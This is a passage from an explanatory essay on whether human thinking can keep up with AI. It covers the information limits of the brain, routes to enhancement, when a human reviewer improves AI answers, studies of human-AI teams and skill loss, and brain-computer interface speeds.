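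But Sauerbrei also called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and the mental work on which people might compete with AI is mostly conscious. Jiang leaves open the possibility of a faster stream of thought that is never expressed in action, because all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies.

Throughput is a poor measure of intelligence. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces at most 4.9 bits per move, whether she is a beginner or the world champion. The champion's moves are better because of the thinking behind them. Throughput is also a poor measure of influence, since a hospital's trustees need only one bit to switch off their AI system. But a person with low throughput can't read, check and approve everything that a fast machine produces.

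### One thought at a time

Nobody knows why people are so slow. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason, because simple decisions don't need many. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many of the results from decision experiments on monkeys. Hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. Yet people seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage.

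One proposed explanation for the speed limit on human thought is evolutionary. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food. Such a creature could move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for several plans at once, and humans may have inherited a brain that follows one plan at a time. If so, a brain with a different design could escape the limit. But no one has found the part of the brain responsible, so no one knows what to change. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit.

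Storage seems much less of a constraint. A person taking in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes. The brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, could hold about 50 terabytes if each stored five bits. That is an upper limit, because many patterns of connections wouldn't make a working brain, but it is more than 10,000 times what a person could consciously learn in a lifetime.

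### Algernon's law

Brains have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. If a small genetic change made people smarter without any drawback, and smarter people left more descendants, the change should have spread long ago. So if an easy way to raise intelligence hasn't already evolved, it probably has a drawback. This argument is called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence doesn't last.

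The argument is strongest against simple fixes. Suppose a company sells a pill that makes people smarter by raising the level of some brain chemical. A mutation could easily have raised the same level, so a buyer should ask what the higher level does to sleep, mood or the risk of seizures.

Benson-Tilsen accepts the law but lists several ways round it. One is that food energy is now plentiful. For most of human history a hungrier brain could mean starvation, but now people could feed it by eating more. Extra energy may have enlarged human brains once already. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out that other great apes spend up to eight hours a day finding food, and that their brains use only about 9 per cent of their calories. She thinks our ancestors could support more neurons only after they learned to cook, about 1.5 million years ago, because cooked food yields more calories.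 Food has become plentiful again, but far too recently for evolution to have responded.

People also want different things from what natural selection favours, which is leaving more descendants. Someone might gladly accept a longer childhood or fewer children in return for a better mind, even though natural selection would weed out such a change. This difference helps only where people don't mind the hidden drawback. A change that caused seizures or psychosis would be bad by anyone's standards.

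Removing harmful mutations is the most convincing way that intelligence might be raised without a hidden drawback. Everyone carries many slightly damaging genetic variants, because selection removes them slowly and new ones appear in every generation. The fact that evolution hasn't eliminated them is therefore not evidence that they are useful. Genetic research would have to establish how much intelligence removing them would add.

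Finally, evolution could use only what living cells can make, so it never used metal wires or radio. Algernon's law doesn't apply to a part that no mutation could have produced, though such a part may fail for other reasons.

### Which limits could move

| Limit | Where it comes from | What might move it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum energy to erase a bit | Physics | Nothing |
| Noise in thin axons | Physics of living cells | Other materials |
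| Signal speed | Physics of living cells | Thicker axons, at a cost in space, or wires |
| The 20-watt budget and low firing rates | Evolved trade-off | More food and better cooling |
| Brain size | Evolved trade-off and development | Surgical birth, a longer period of growth |
| One train of thought at a time | Perhaps an evolved design | Unknown |
| Learning periods that end in childhood | Development | Changes made before birth, perhaps drugs |

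The evolved trade-offs look the easiest to change, because people can now tolerate downsides that their ancestors couldn't. But extra neurons need extra wiring, and faster firing needs extra energy, so relaxing one limit usually means running into another.

The way a brain develops limits who could benefit from changing it. It grows in a fixed order, starting in the embryo, and much of its wiring is in place before the person is old enough to consent to a change. In an adult, many of the genes that guided this growth are no longer active, and some periods of easy learning have passed. A change that would work well in an embryo may therefore do little for adults, who would be most of the people alive when it became available.

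The basic design may also be hard to change. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth notes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but arrange their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory in much the same way. This arrangement may be the best that neurons can do, or only the best that evolution could reach in small steps, each of which had to produce a working animal.

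### How much room is left

The gap between average people and the most able is the best evidence that brains can improve. IQ tests set the average at 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so about one person in 44 scores 130 or more, and about one in 2,300 scores at least 150. A gain of 30 to 50 points would bring an average person to those levels. People who score that high don't need twice the food or a head twice the size, so greatly increasing an average person's intelligence requires nothing that a human brain can't already do.

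If IQ followed a bell curve even at the extremes, one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today, would score 190 or higher, which is six standard deviations above the average. No test can confirm this, because test makers compare people with samples of only thousands. IQ is also a ranking, so a score of 190 doesn't mean thinking 1.9 times as well as the average person.

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. On the same bell curve, one person in a trillion would score that high. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably no one ever has. He chose the target because he thinks humanity needs such people to handle AI safely, and he avoids going higher because of the risks. The target isn't an estimate of what a brain can do. He also says he made up the numbers in his table comparing the methods.

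Matching the most capable people known may no longer be enough to keep pace with AI, which has already overtaken them in parts of mathematics. Raising everyone to their level would still be an enormous gain for humanity.

*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* proposes judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to the most that is physically possible. No one knows where people fall on that scale. One of the two energy estimates implies that a brain could handle about 1.3 times as much information for the same power, and the other implies 17 million times as much. Neither figure can be converted into intelligence, because a brain that handled twice as many bits might not solve problems any better.

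If the full factor of 17 million could be converted into ability, which is a very generous assumption, M in the race model would be 17 million, allowing 24 doublings. People could then keep up for 120 years if AI's ability doubled every five years, or for 12 years if it doubled every six months. A brain that efficient would have to work without ion channels and spikes, so it would no longer be a living brain of the kind we have.

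## Working with AI tools

AI tools don't change the brain, so they aren't limited by what neurons can do. They are the only route to augmentation already in mass use, and they take the least time to reach users. The main question is whether people still contribute enough that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

### When a person improves the result

Suppose an AI answers a question and a person then reviews the answer. The AI is right with probability a. The person corrects a share c of its errors, but also spoils a share f of its right answers by changing them. The pair is right with probability

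a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right answers that survive the review, and the second counts the errors that the person fixes. The person helps only if the fixes outnumber the spoiled answers, which requires

c/f > a/(1 − a).

A careful reviewer might fix half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and change only one right answer in fifty to a wrong one (f = 0.02). The table shows how this reviewer performs as the AI improves.

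| AI is right (a) | Pair is right | Errors per 1,000, AI alone | Errors per 1,000, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.860 | 250 | 140 |
| 0.90 | 0.932 | 100 | 68 |
| 0.96 | 0.961 | 40 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 1 | 20 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so review lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 96.2 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who fixes half its errors would have to spoil fewer than one in 198 of its right answers to improve on it.

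The weaker radiologist in the hospital example caught half of the tumours the machine missed (c = 0.5). If he also dismissed 2 per cent of the real tumours it had found, the pair would miss 3.9 in 100 instead of 2, barely fewer than the 4 the machine would miss alone.

A person who checks an AI's readings of scans could do better by reviewing fewer of them. Suppose an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time gives 1,000 answers and marks 50 as doubtful, and 8 of its 10 errors are among those 50. If a careful reviewer checks only the 50, she corrects 4 errors and makes about 1 right answer wrong. That leaves about 7 errors, compared with 10 for the AI alone and 25 if she reviews everything. This works only if the AI can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

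### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he proposed a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and they tied 3–3.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Both entries from the chess supercomputer Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two ordinary American club players rated 1685 and 1398. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters.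 In an essay quoted at length in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), Kasparov credited their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

Players called these teams centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) says that centaurs consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although chess programs were already superhuman. The results were a little more mixed. The team that won the second tournament was driven by the chess computer Hydra (ChessBase, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006), and a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying round of the sixth (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). In 2017 an engine won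 a large freestyle event, and the best centaur came third.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, so every serious competitor is a centaur, a human working with an engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how winning became harder as engines improved. In 1996 he won a major event with nine more wins than losses. For the world title he needed only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He used to beat engines by finding plans that extended further ahead than they could calculate, but engines based on neural networks removed most of those chances.

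The next final was more extreme. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins resulted from one player's death, and ten people shared the title.

These draws are weaker evidence than they seem, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and even a person who improved on the engine might be unable to win. But if human skill still made much difference, the best players should sometimes have beaten the others, and none did.

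Shoresh and Loewenstein investigated why the human advantage fades. They built teams from Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, and Leela, a program that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, called the manager, chose between their suggestions. The team played 1,000 games against another engine with each manager tested. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as half a point.

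| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained on the results of the team's games | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess but still chose better than the strong engine. One explanation is that the engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although its weaker teammates would have to play it. This fits Kasparov's view that the amateurs won by knowing their machines.

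When the researchers replaced Leela with much stronger versions, neither realistic manager could improve on Leela alone, but the oracle still could. So the weaker partner still offered some useful moves, but the realistic managers couldn't identify them. In terms of the formula, they could no longer raise c without also raising f. The oracle's score overstates what a human could add, though, because no real player can simulate an opponent exactly.

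### Experiments on human-AI teams

Outside chess, the largest early review was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

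On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people working with the AI were right 90 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. The formula implies that people corrected at least 63 per cent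 of the AI's errors on the birds, but replaced at least 5 per cent of its right answers on the reviews with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors there.

Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images, and used AI agents to find and read the studies. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two reviews' intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that teamwork has become less effective.

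Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. The review also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the studies must have used models well behind those of late 2026. The formula predicts that as models improve, there will be more tasks on which a reviewer makes the result worse.

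Human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work than when both did the whole task. The finding is exploratory, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense, since a person who does a separate part of a job can't spoil the AI's part. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned parts of a task in advance.

The best recent evidence for real teamwork comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026). It analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone 71 per cent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right only 39 per cent of the time alone but still raised people's scores by about 16 percentage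 points. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

The formula leaves out this kind of gain because it assumes the AI's answer is fixed before the person sees it. In a conversation, a good question or an objection can lead the AI to a better answer, which in effect raises *a*. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received AI advice but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

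They also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. People who were better at judging what the AI knew got better answers from it, although they were no better at solving problems by themselves. This skill might last longer than expertise in any one subject. But both models date from 2024. When an AI is 71 per cent accurate, a reviewer helps if c is more than about two and a half times f. At 99 per cent accuracy, c must be more than 99 times f. The study can't show whether conversation would still help with an AI that good.

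Another way to combine people and AI is to use the judgments of both without giving either the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. That advantage would shrink if their mistakes became more alike. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data and assumptions.

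### Research in 2026

Scientists now use AI on problems whose answers nobody yet knows. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

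A laboratory that generates ten hypotheses a month and can test eight adds two to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and testing doesn't speed up, the backlog grows by twelve a month. In one sense the scientists then matter more than before, because nothing gets finished without them. But they contribute by doing the slow part, and any AI or robot that speeds up testing will take away some of that role.

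The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to measure time savings directly. Google, which sells AI, also took part in the survey of scientists.

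An example from theoretical computer science shows more clearly who did what. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that no method could solve it for n numbers in substantially fewer than about n² steps. They made a similar assumption, with n³, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first change would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even ignoring overhead. The work matters for theory because many other results depended on the old assumptions.

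An internal Anthropic model found the proof. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up, the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. Their work counts as a contribution by the strict test because the published result is stronger than what the AI produced alone. A simpler proof is also easier for others to check and build on.

Still, the AI had taken the hardest step, which experts had failed to take for decades. The people who improved its proof were leading specialists in the field, so very few others could have done the same. It is also unclear how long even they will be needed for this, since an AI can also try to simplify proofs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that people and AI need explicit coordination to work well together, and that keeping a human "ceremonially" involved is not enough.

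### The cyborg period

The blog post *Cyborg Periods* divides the history of each field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In what it calls the cyborg period, each has strengths the other lacks, so people and AI together outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing or hinder the work. Fields go through these periods at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period.

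A comment under the post suggests a practical test, which is to ask how you would spend $1,000 on a project to get the best result. In the human period, you would spend it all on people. In the cyborg period, you would pay for both people and AI, and would still do so if the price of one changed tenfold. In the AI period, you would spend it all on AI, and moving even a dollar to people would make the result worse. By this test, a person who doesn't reduce accuracy could still not be worth hiring, if spending the same money on computing power would improve the result more.

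The formula shows how long a person who reviews an AI's answers might keep improving them. Suppose the AI starts out wrong 10 per cent of the time and halves its error rate every year. The careful reviewer with c = 0.5 and f = 0.02 stops helping after about 17 months. If she spoiled only one right answer in 500, a tenth as many as before, she would go on helping for a little over four and a half years. This tenfold improvement adds just over three years, just as raising the brain's ceiling added only a little time in the race model. The real period would probably be shorter, because the errors that remain as an AI improves tend to be the hardest to spot.

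In games, the cyborg period, when human-AI teams ("centaurs") could outplay AI alone, was short. The essayist Gwern, whose comment avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, estimated that it lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. He thought it would have been shorter in chess if more people had been working on chess programs. A reader objected that we can learn little about the rest of human work from games with fixed rules and no hidden information. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had readily generalised from chess while centaurs were winning.

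Both have a point. An AI can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, but it can't run a company millions of times. Where results are slow or hard to judge, the AI's accuracy should rise more slowly and the period should last longer. But people also find it hard to spot errors in such work, so their c may be low too. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI agents working alone still can't complete most freelance projects, so the period is far from over in much ordinary work.

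Speed can also end the period. People process about ten bits per second and can't keep up with everything a fast AI produces, so an organisation that insists on human review must accept long delays or very shallow checks. It might still keep people involved for the sake of control. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the careful reviewer would raise the number of errors by about 15 per 1,000 answers.

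People also tell an AI what they want. The comment's author was unsure whether a field in which people supplied only preferences would count as part of the cyborg period or the AI period. The hospital's trustees would supply only preferences, so they would have influence but no part in the diagnosis.

### Does relying on AI weaken skills?

So far c has been a fixed number, but using AI may change it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't cover long-term effects such as learning or keeping skills. A few other studies have tested these effects directly.

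The largest trial is reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version designed to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same.

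In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and gave an AI assistant to half of them, chosen at random. The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers who had asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had just let it write the code.

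Both trials tested people learning a skill, so they don't show whether using AI weakens skills people already have. The best-known evidence on that comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall.

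The usual reply is that tools have always made people lose some skills and gain others. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. People probably did memorise less once they could write, but they could also build on far more knowledge than anyone could remember. Erler and Müller use the calculator as a modern example. Our mental arithmetic gets worse, but hardly anyone minds, because the calculator is almost never wrong and people have gone on to harder mathematics.

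Chess supports the reply too. The quality of elite players' own moves has improved steadily over four decades, even as engines went from weak to unbeatable. Engines don't seem to have caused a sudden improvement, but they clearly haven't ruined players' skill. One likely reason is that players train with engines but must compete without them, so they can't let the machine do all their thinking.

The reply works best for tools that are very reliable, or that leave the harder part of the work to people. Licklider lost nothing important if a computer plotted his graphs, because he still had to interpret them. AI can increasingly do the interpreting too, but it still makes mistakes, and people who rely on it may lose the skill they need to catch them. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the careful reviewer helps as long as she fixes at least 18 per cent of its errors. If years of reliance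 cut the share she fixes from 50 per cent to 10, the AI would be more accurate without her.

Whether people keep their skills depends heavily on how they use the tools. A school can choose a version that gives hints instead of answers, and a hospital can have its doctors work without AI on some days to stay in practice. Both take extra time now to build or maintain skills for later, so a business under pressure to deliver will be tempted to skip them. The loss of skill is easiest to overlook among junior staff, who learn by doing routine work. If AI does that work instead, there may be few experts left in twenty years who can improve on what it produces.

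## Connecting the brain to computers

However good AI tools become, people still work with them by typing, talking and reading. Advocates of brain-computer interfaces think this slow exchange holds people back, and that a direct link to the brain would fix it. So far, companies and universities have built such links mainly for people who can no longer move or speak. These devices restore part of a lost ability, which doesn't establish whether they could raise a healthy person's abilities above normal.

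### How an implant reads and writes

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech*, describe one of the most thoroughly tested systems. Its user is a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Few people can understand his speech, but when he tries to talk, his brain still sends out the commands. The system turns them into text in four steps:

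1. Recording. Surgeons placed four small grids in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Each grid has 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, which pick up tiny voltage changes when neurons near them fire. A computer measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second.
2. Cleaning. Software removes slow drifts and any noise that a whole grid shares. For each electrode it then counts the sharp voltage dips that mark a firing neuron, and measures the strength of the signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
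3. Finding the sounds. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network uses those numbers to estimate how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 sounds of American English.
4. Finding the words. Language models combine these estimates with knowledge of which words tend to follow which, and pick the likeliest sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A synthetic voice modelled on his own, from before the illness, can then speak it.

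The network has to learn which signals in this man's brain correspond to each sound. Researchers showed him sentences and asked him to say them, so they knew which sentence each recording matched. The signals also shift a little from day to day, so the software keeps retraining itself while he talks.

Almost everything the electrodes record gets thrown away. They supply 7.7 million measurements a second, from which the system extracts about one word.

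The man also uses the same electrodes to move a cursor. He imagines moving his right hand, and another decoder converts the resulting brain activity into the cursor's direction and speed.

To write a signal into the brain, the device passes a small current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around it fire. Jiang cites a trial in which artificial touch sensations helped a paralysed person to control a robotic arm, as well as stimulators that detect and interrupt the abnormal rhythms of epilepsy. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that both reads and writes brain signals for a person with complete tetraplegia, who had lost movement and feeling in the hand. Writing is much cruder than reading, because the current activates every nearby neuron at once, whatever each was doing. It can produce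 a sense of touch on a finger, but nobody has used it to put a fact or an opinion into a brain.

### How fast patients communicate

Over 19 months, the man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he had managed about 7 words a minute through a trained interpreter or with a head-controlled mouse.

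When he read sentences aloud from a screen as best he could, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right at 31 words a minute. Mouthing them silently was less tiring and faster, at 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* reported that an earlier version made about as few errors as healthy people reading a paragraph aloud.

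The system was less accurate in free conversation. The man marked 53 per cent of his sentences as completely right at the first attempt. His sentences averaged 11 words, and if each word independently had a 96.5 per cent chance of being right, about 68 per cent of sentences that long would be completely right. So the copying tests overstate how well the system works in ordinary life, though he marked strictly and often ran several sentences together.

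Neuralink has reported a higher speed in its speech trial, but with less evidence. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's 28 October announcement, one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. The company did not say what the task was or whether the speed has lasted.

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a system that lets other patients type by decoding their attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. One participant typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. According to Nature Asia, that is 81 per cent of the speed of a healthy person typing on a phone, and the other participant reached only 47 characters a minute. Neuralink's users have reached 40 words a minute in a similar way,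 according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

The table converts these speeds into information throughput using Zheng and Meister's rule for typists, which assumes five letters per word and one bit per letter.

| Who, and how | Words per minute | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with ALS, free use at home | 56 | 47% of sentences not fully right at first | 4.7 |
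| Same man, copying silently | 50 | 3.5% of words | 4.1 |
| Same man, copying aloud | 31 | under 1% of words | 2.6 |
| Neuralink speech trial, one participant | 75 | 5.8% of words | 6.3 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | not given | 3.3 |
| Attempted typing, faster of two participants | 22 | 1.6% of words | 1.8 |
| Healthy person typing on a phone | 23–27 | | 1.9–2.3 |
| Very fast healthy typist | 120 | | 10 |
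| Healthy conversation | 160 | | 13 |

The lower figure for phone typing comes from *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of the field, and the figure for conversation comes from The Star's *Text-to-speech brain implant restores ALS patient's voice* (2024).

The implant was an eightfold improvement for the man with ALS, but a healthy person who used it instead of speaking would communicate at about a third of their normal speed. Neuralink's stated goal for its speech trial is 140 words a minute, still a little slower than ordinary talk.

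Implants have come closest to exceeding normal human ability at moving a cursor. Researchers measure this by asking people to hit one tile in a grid with the cursor. With 196 tiles, each hit is worth 7.6 bits. The man with ALS scored 2.9 bits per second, or one tile every 2.6 seconds. Healthy people using a mouse score 8 to 10, Tesla North reports, and one of Neuralink's 21 participants has scored above 10. That person points about as well as someone with a working hand, perhaps slightly better. This is a remarkable gain for someone who is paralysed, but an office worker who can already use a mouse would gain almost nothing.

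Even for patients, an implant isn't always faster than a device that needs no surgery. When Card and colleagues gave the man a grid of only 36 large tiles, he scored 1.7 bits per second with the implant and 2.6 with a camera that tracked his eyes. He was faster with the implant only when the tiles were small.

### The case for merging

In 2017 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge would look like (Torres, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026). Musk founded Neuralink on a similar hope, with the long-term aim of raising the bandwidth between people and machines until people can reach a symbiosis with AI. In 2024 he predicted that users would beat the world record for bits per second by orders of magnitude in the coming years, according to Popular Science's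 *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, makes the argument at most length. AI is improving faster than people's means of directing it, because they still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet calls this the bandwidth problem. One response is to constrain AI from outside, which he expects to hold for only a few years. The other is to couple human values and intentions to the machine directly. Brain interfaces would help with this in three ways:

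- The brain would serve as a model for the design of an aligned AI.
- Brain recordings would let an AI learn what people want without having to infer it from what they write.
- A wider link would let people direct more of what the AI does.

Pugnet thinks people have only a brief period in which to settle the terms, before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* gives another reason to think merging is technically feasible. Large neural networks and brains both represent a concept as a pattern of activity across many units. If the two patterns carry the same content, a fairly simple mathematical mapping could translate one into the other. A person could then load a skill as a computer loads a software module, or share a memory without putting it into words. On this view, the only fundamental obstacle is the limit on how much an implant can read and write,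 and good enough interfaces could arrive within a few decades.

Some companies already speak of enhancement. Paradromics (2026) says its platform is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities". In September it announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had held a live phone conversation with her grandchildren through a fully implanted wireless device. The chief executive, Matt Angle, said the company was also building a link between human intention and AI that would soon let users query and control AI models. In *A Path to BCI for All*, e184 calls for interfaces for nine billion people and treats medical uses as only part of their purpose.

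All of these arguments assume that a healthy mind contains much more than it can express, or could absorb much more than the senses deliver. Paralysed people plainly do have much more to say than they can express. When the researchers let the woman say whatever she liked, her first sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say."

### Channel or decision?

The same brain implant can help a paralysed person much more than someone who already types quickly. Suppose a manager needs 25 minutes to decide what to say in 300 words of instructions for an AI system, and another 5 to type them at 60 words a minute. A brain link that transmitted the words instantly would cut the job from 30 minutes to 25. Her paralysed colleague thinks just as fast but types 6.3 words a minute, so the same job takes him 73 minutes. An implant that let him write at 56 words a minute would cut that to 30.

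Jiang generalizes this point by distinguishing three kinds of bandwidth. An implant has a physical capacity, which depends on its electrodes. Software can distinguish a limited number of brain states in the recordings. The person can form, choose and confirm only some of those states as things they mean to express. Adding electrodes directly raises the physical capacity and usually helps software distinguish more states, but it may do very little to increase the number the person can deliberately express.

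Before its human trials, Paradromics measured more than 200 bits per second through its device, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, compared with the roughly 40 bits per second it credits to transcribed speech. The test is good evidence that the hardware won't limit how fast a patient can communicate, though no patient has expressed anything at 200 bits per second.

In a 2017 study, the best of three patients scored 3.7 bits per second with a cursor. The hundredfold increase Musk predicts would mean hitting about 49 tiles a second on the 196-tile grid. The electrodes might well carry signals that fast, but the user would have to choose that many targets every second.

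Jiang attributes the slowness to how people divide up a task. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn. Practised routines in the brain and spinal cord then move the fingers, helped by touch, sight and the cube's mechanism. An implant could replace the fingers, but the solver would still have to choose the next turn. Similarly, friends can convey a great deal in a few words because they already share so much, and a faster link wouldn't give the speaker the next idea any sooner.

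Patients' results support this in part. The man with the attempted-typing implant began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the decoder's design stayed the same throughout and its accuracy was stable. His skill, rather than the implant, had therefore been limiting his speed. By contrast, the man with ALS sped up from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped voicing his words, so the effort of using his body had been slowing him down. He also lost accuracy, which better electrodes might restore.

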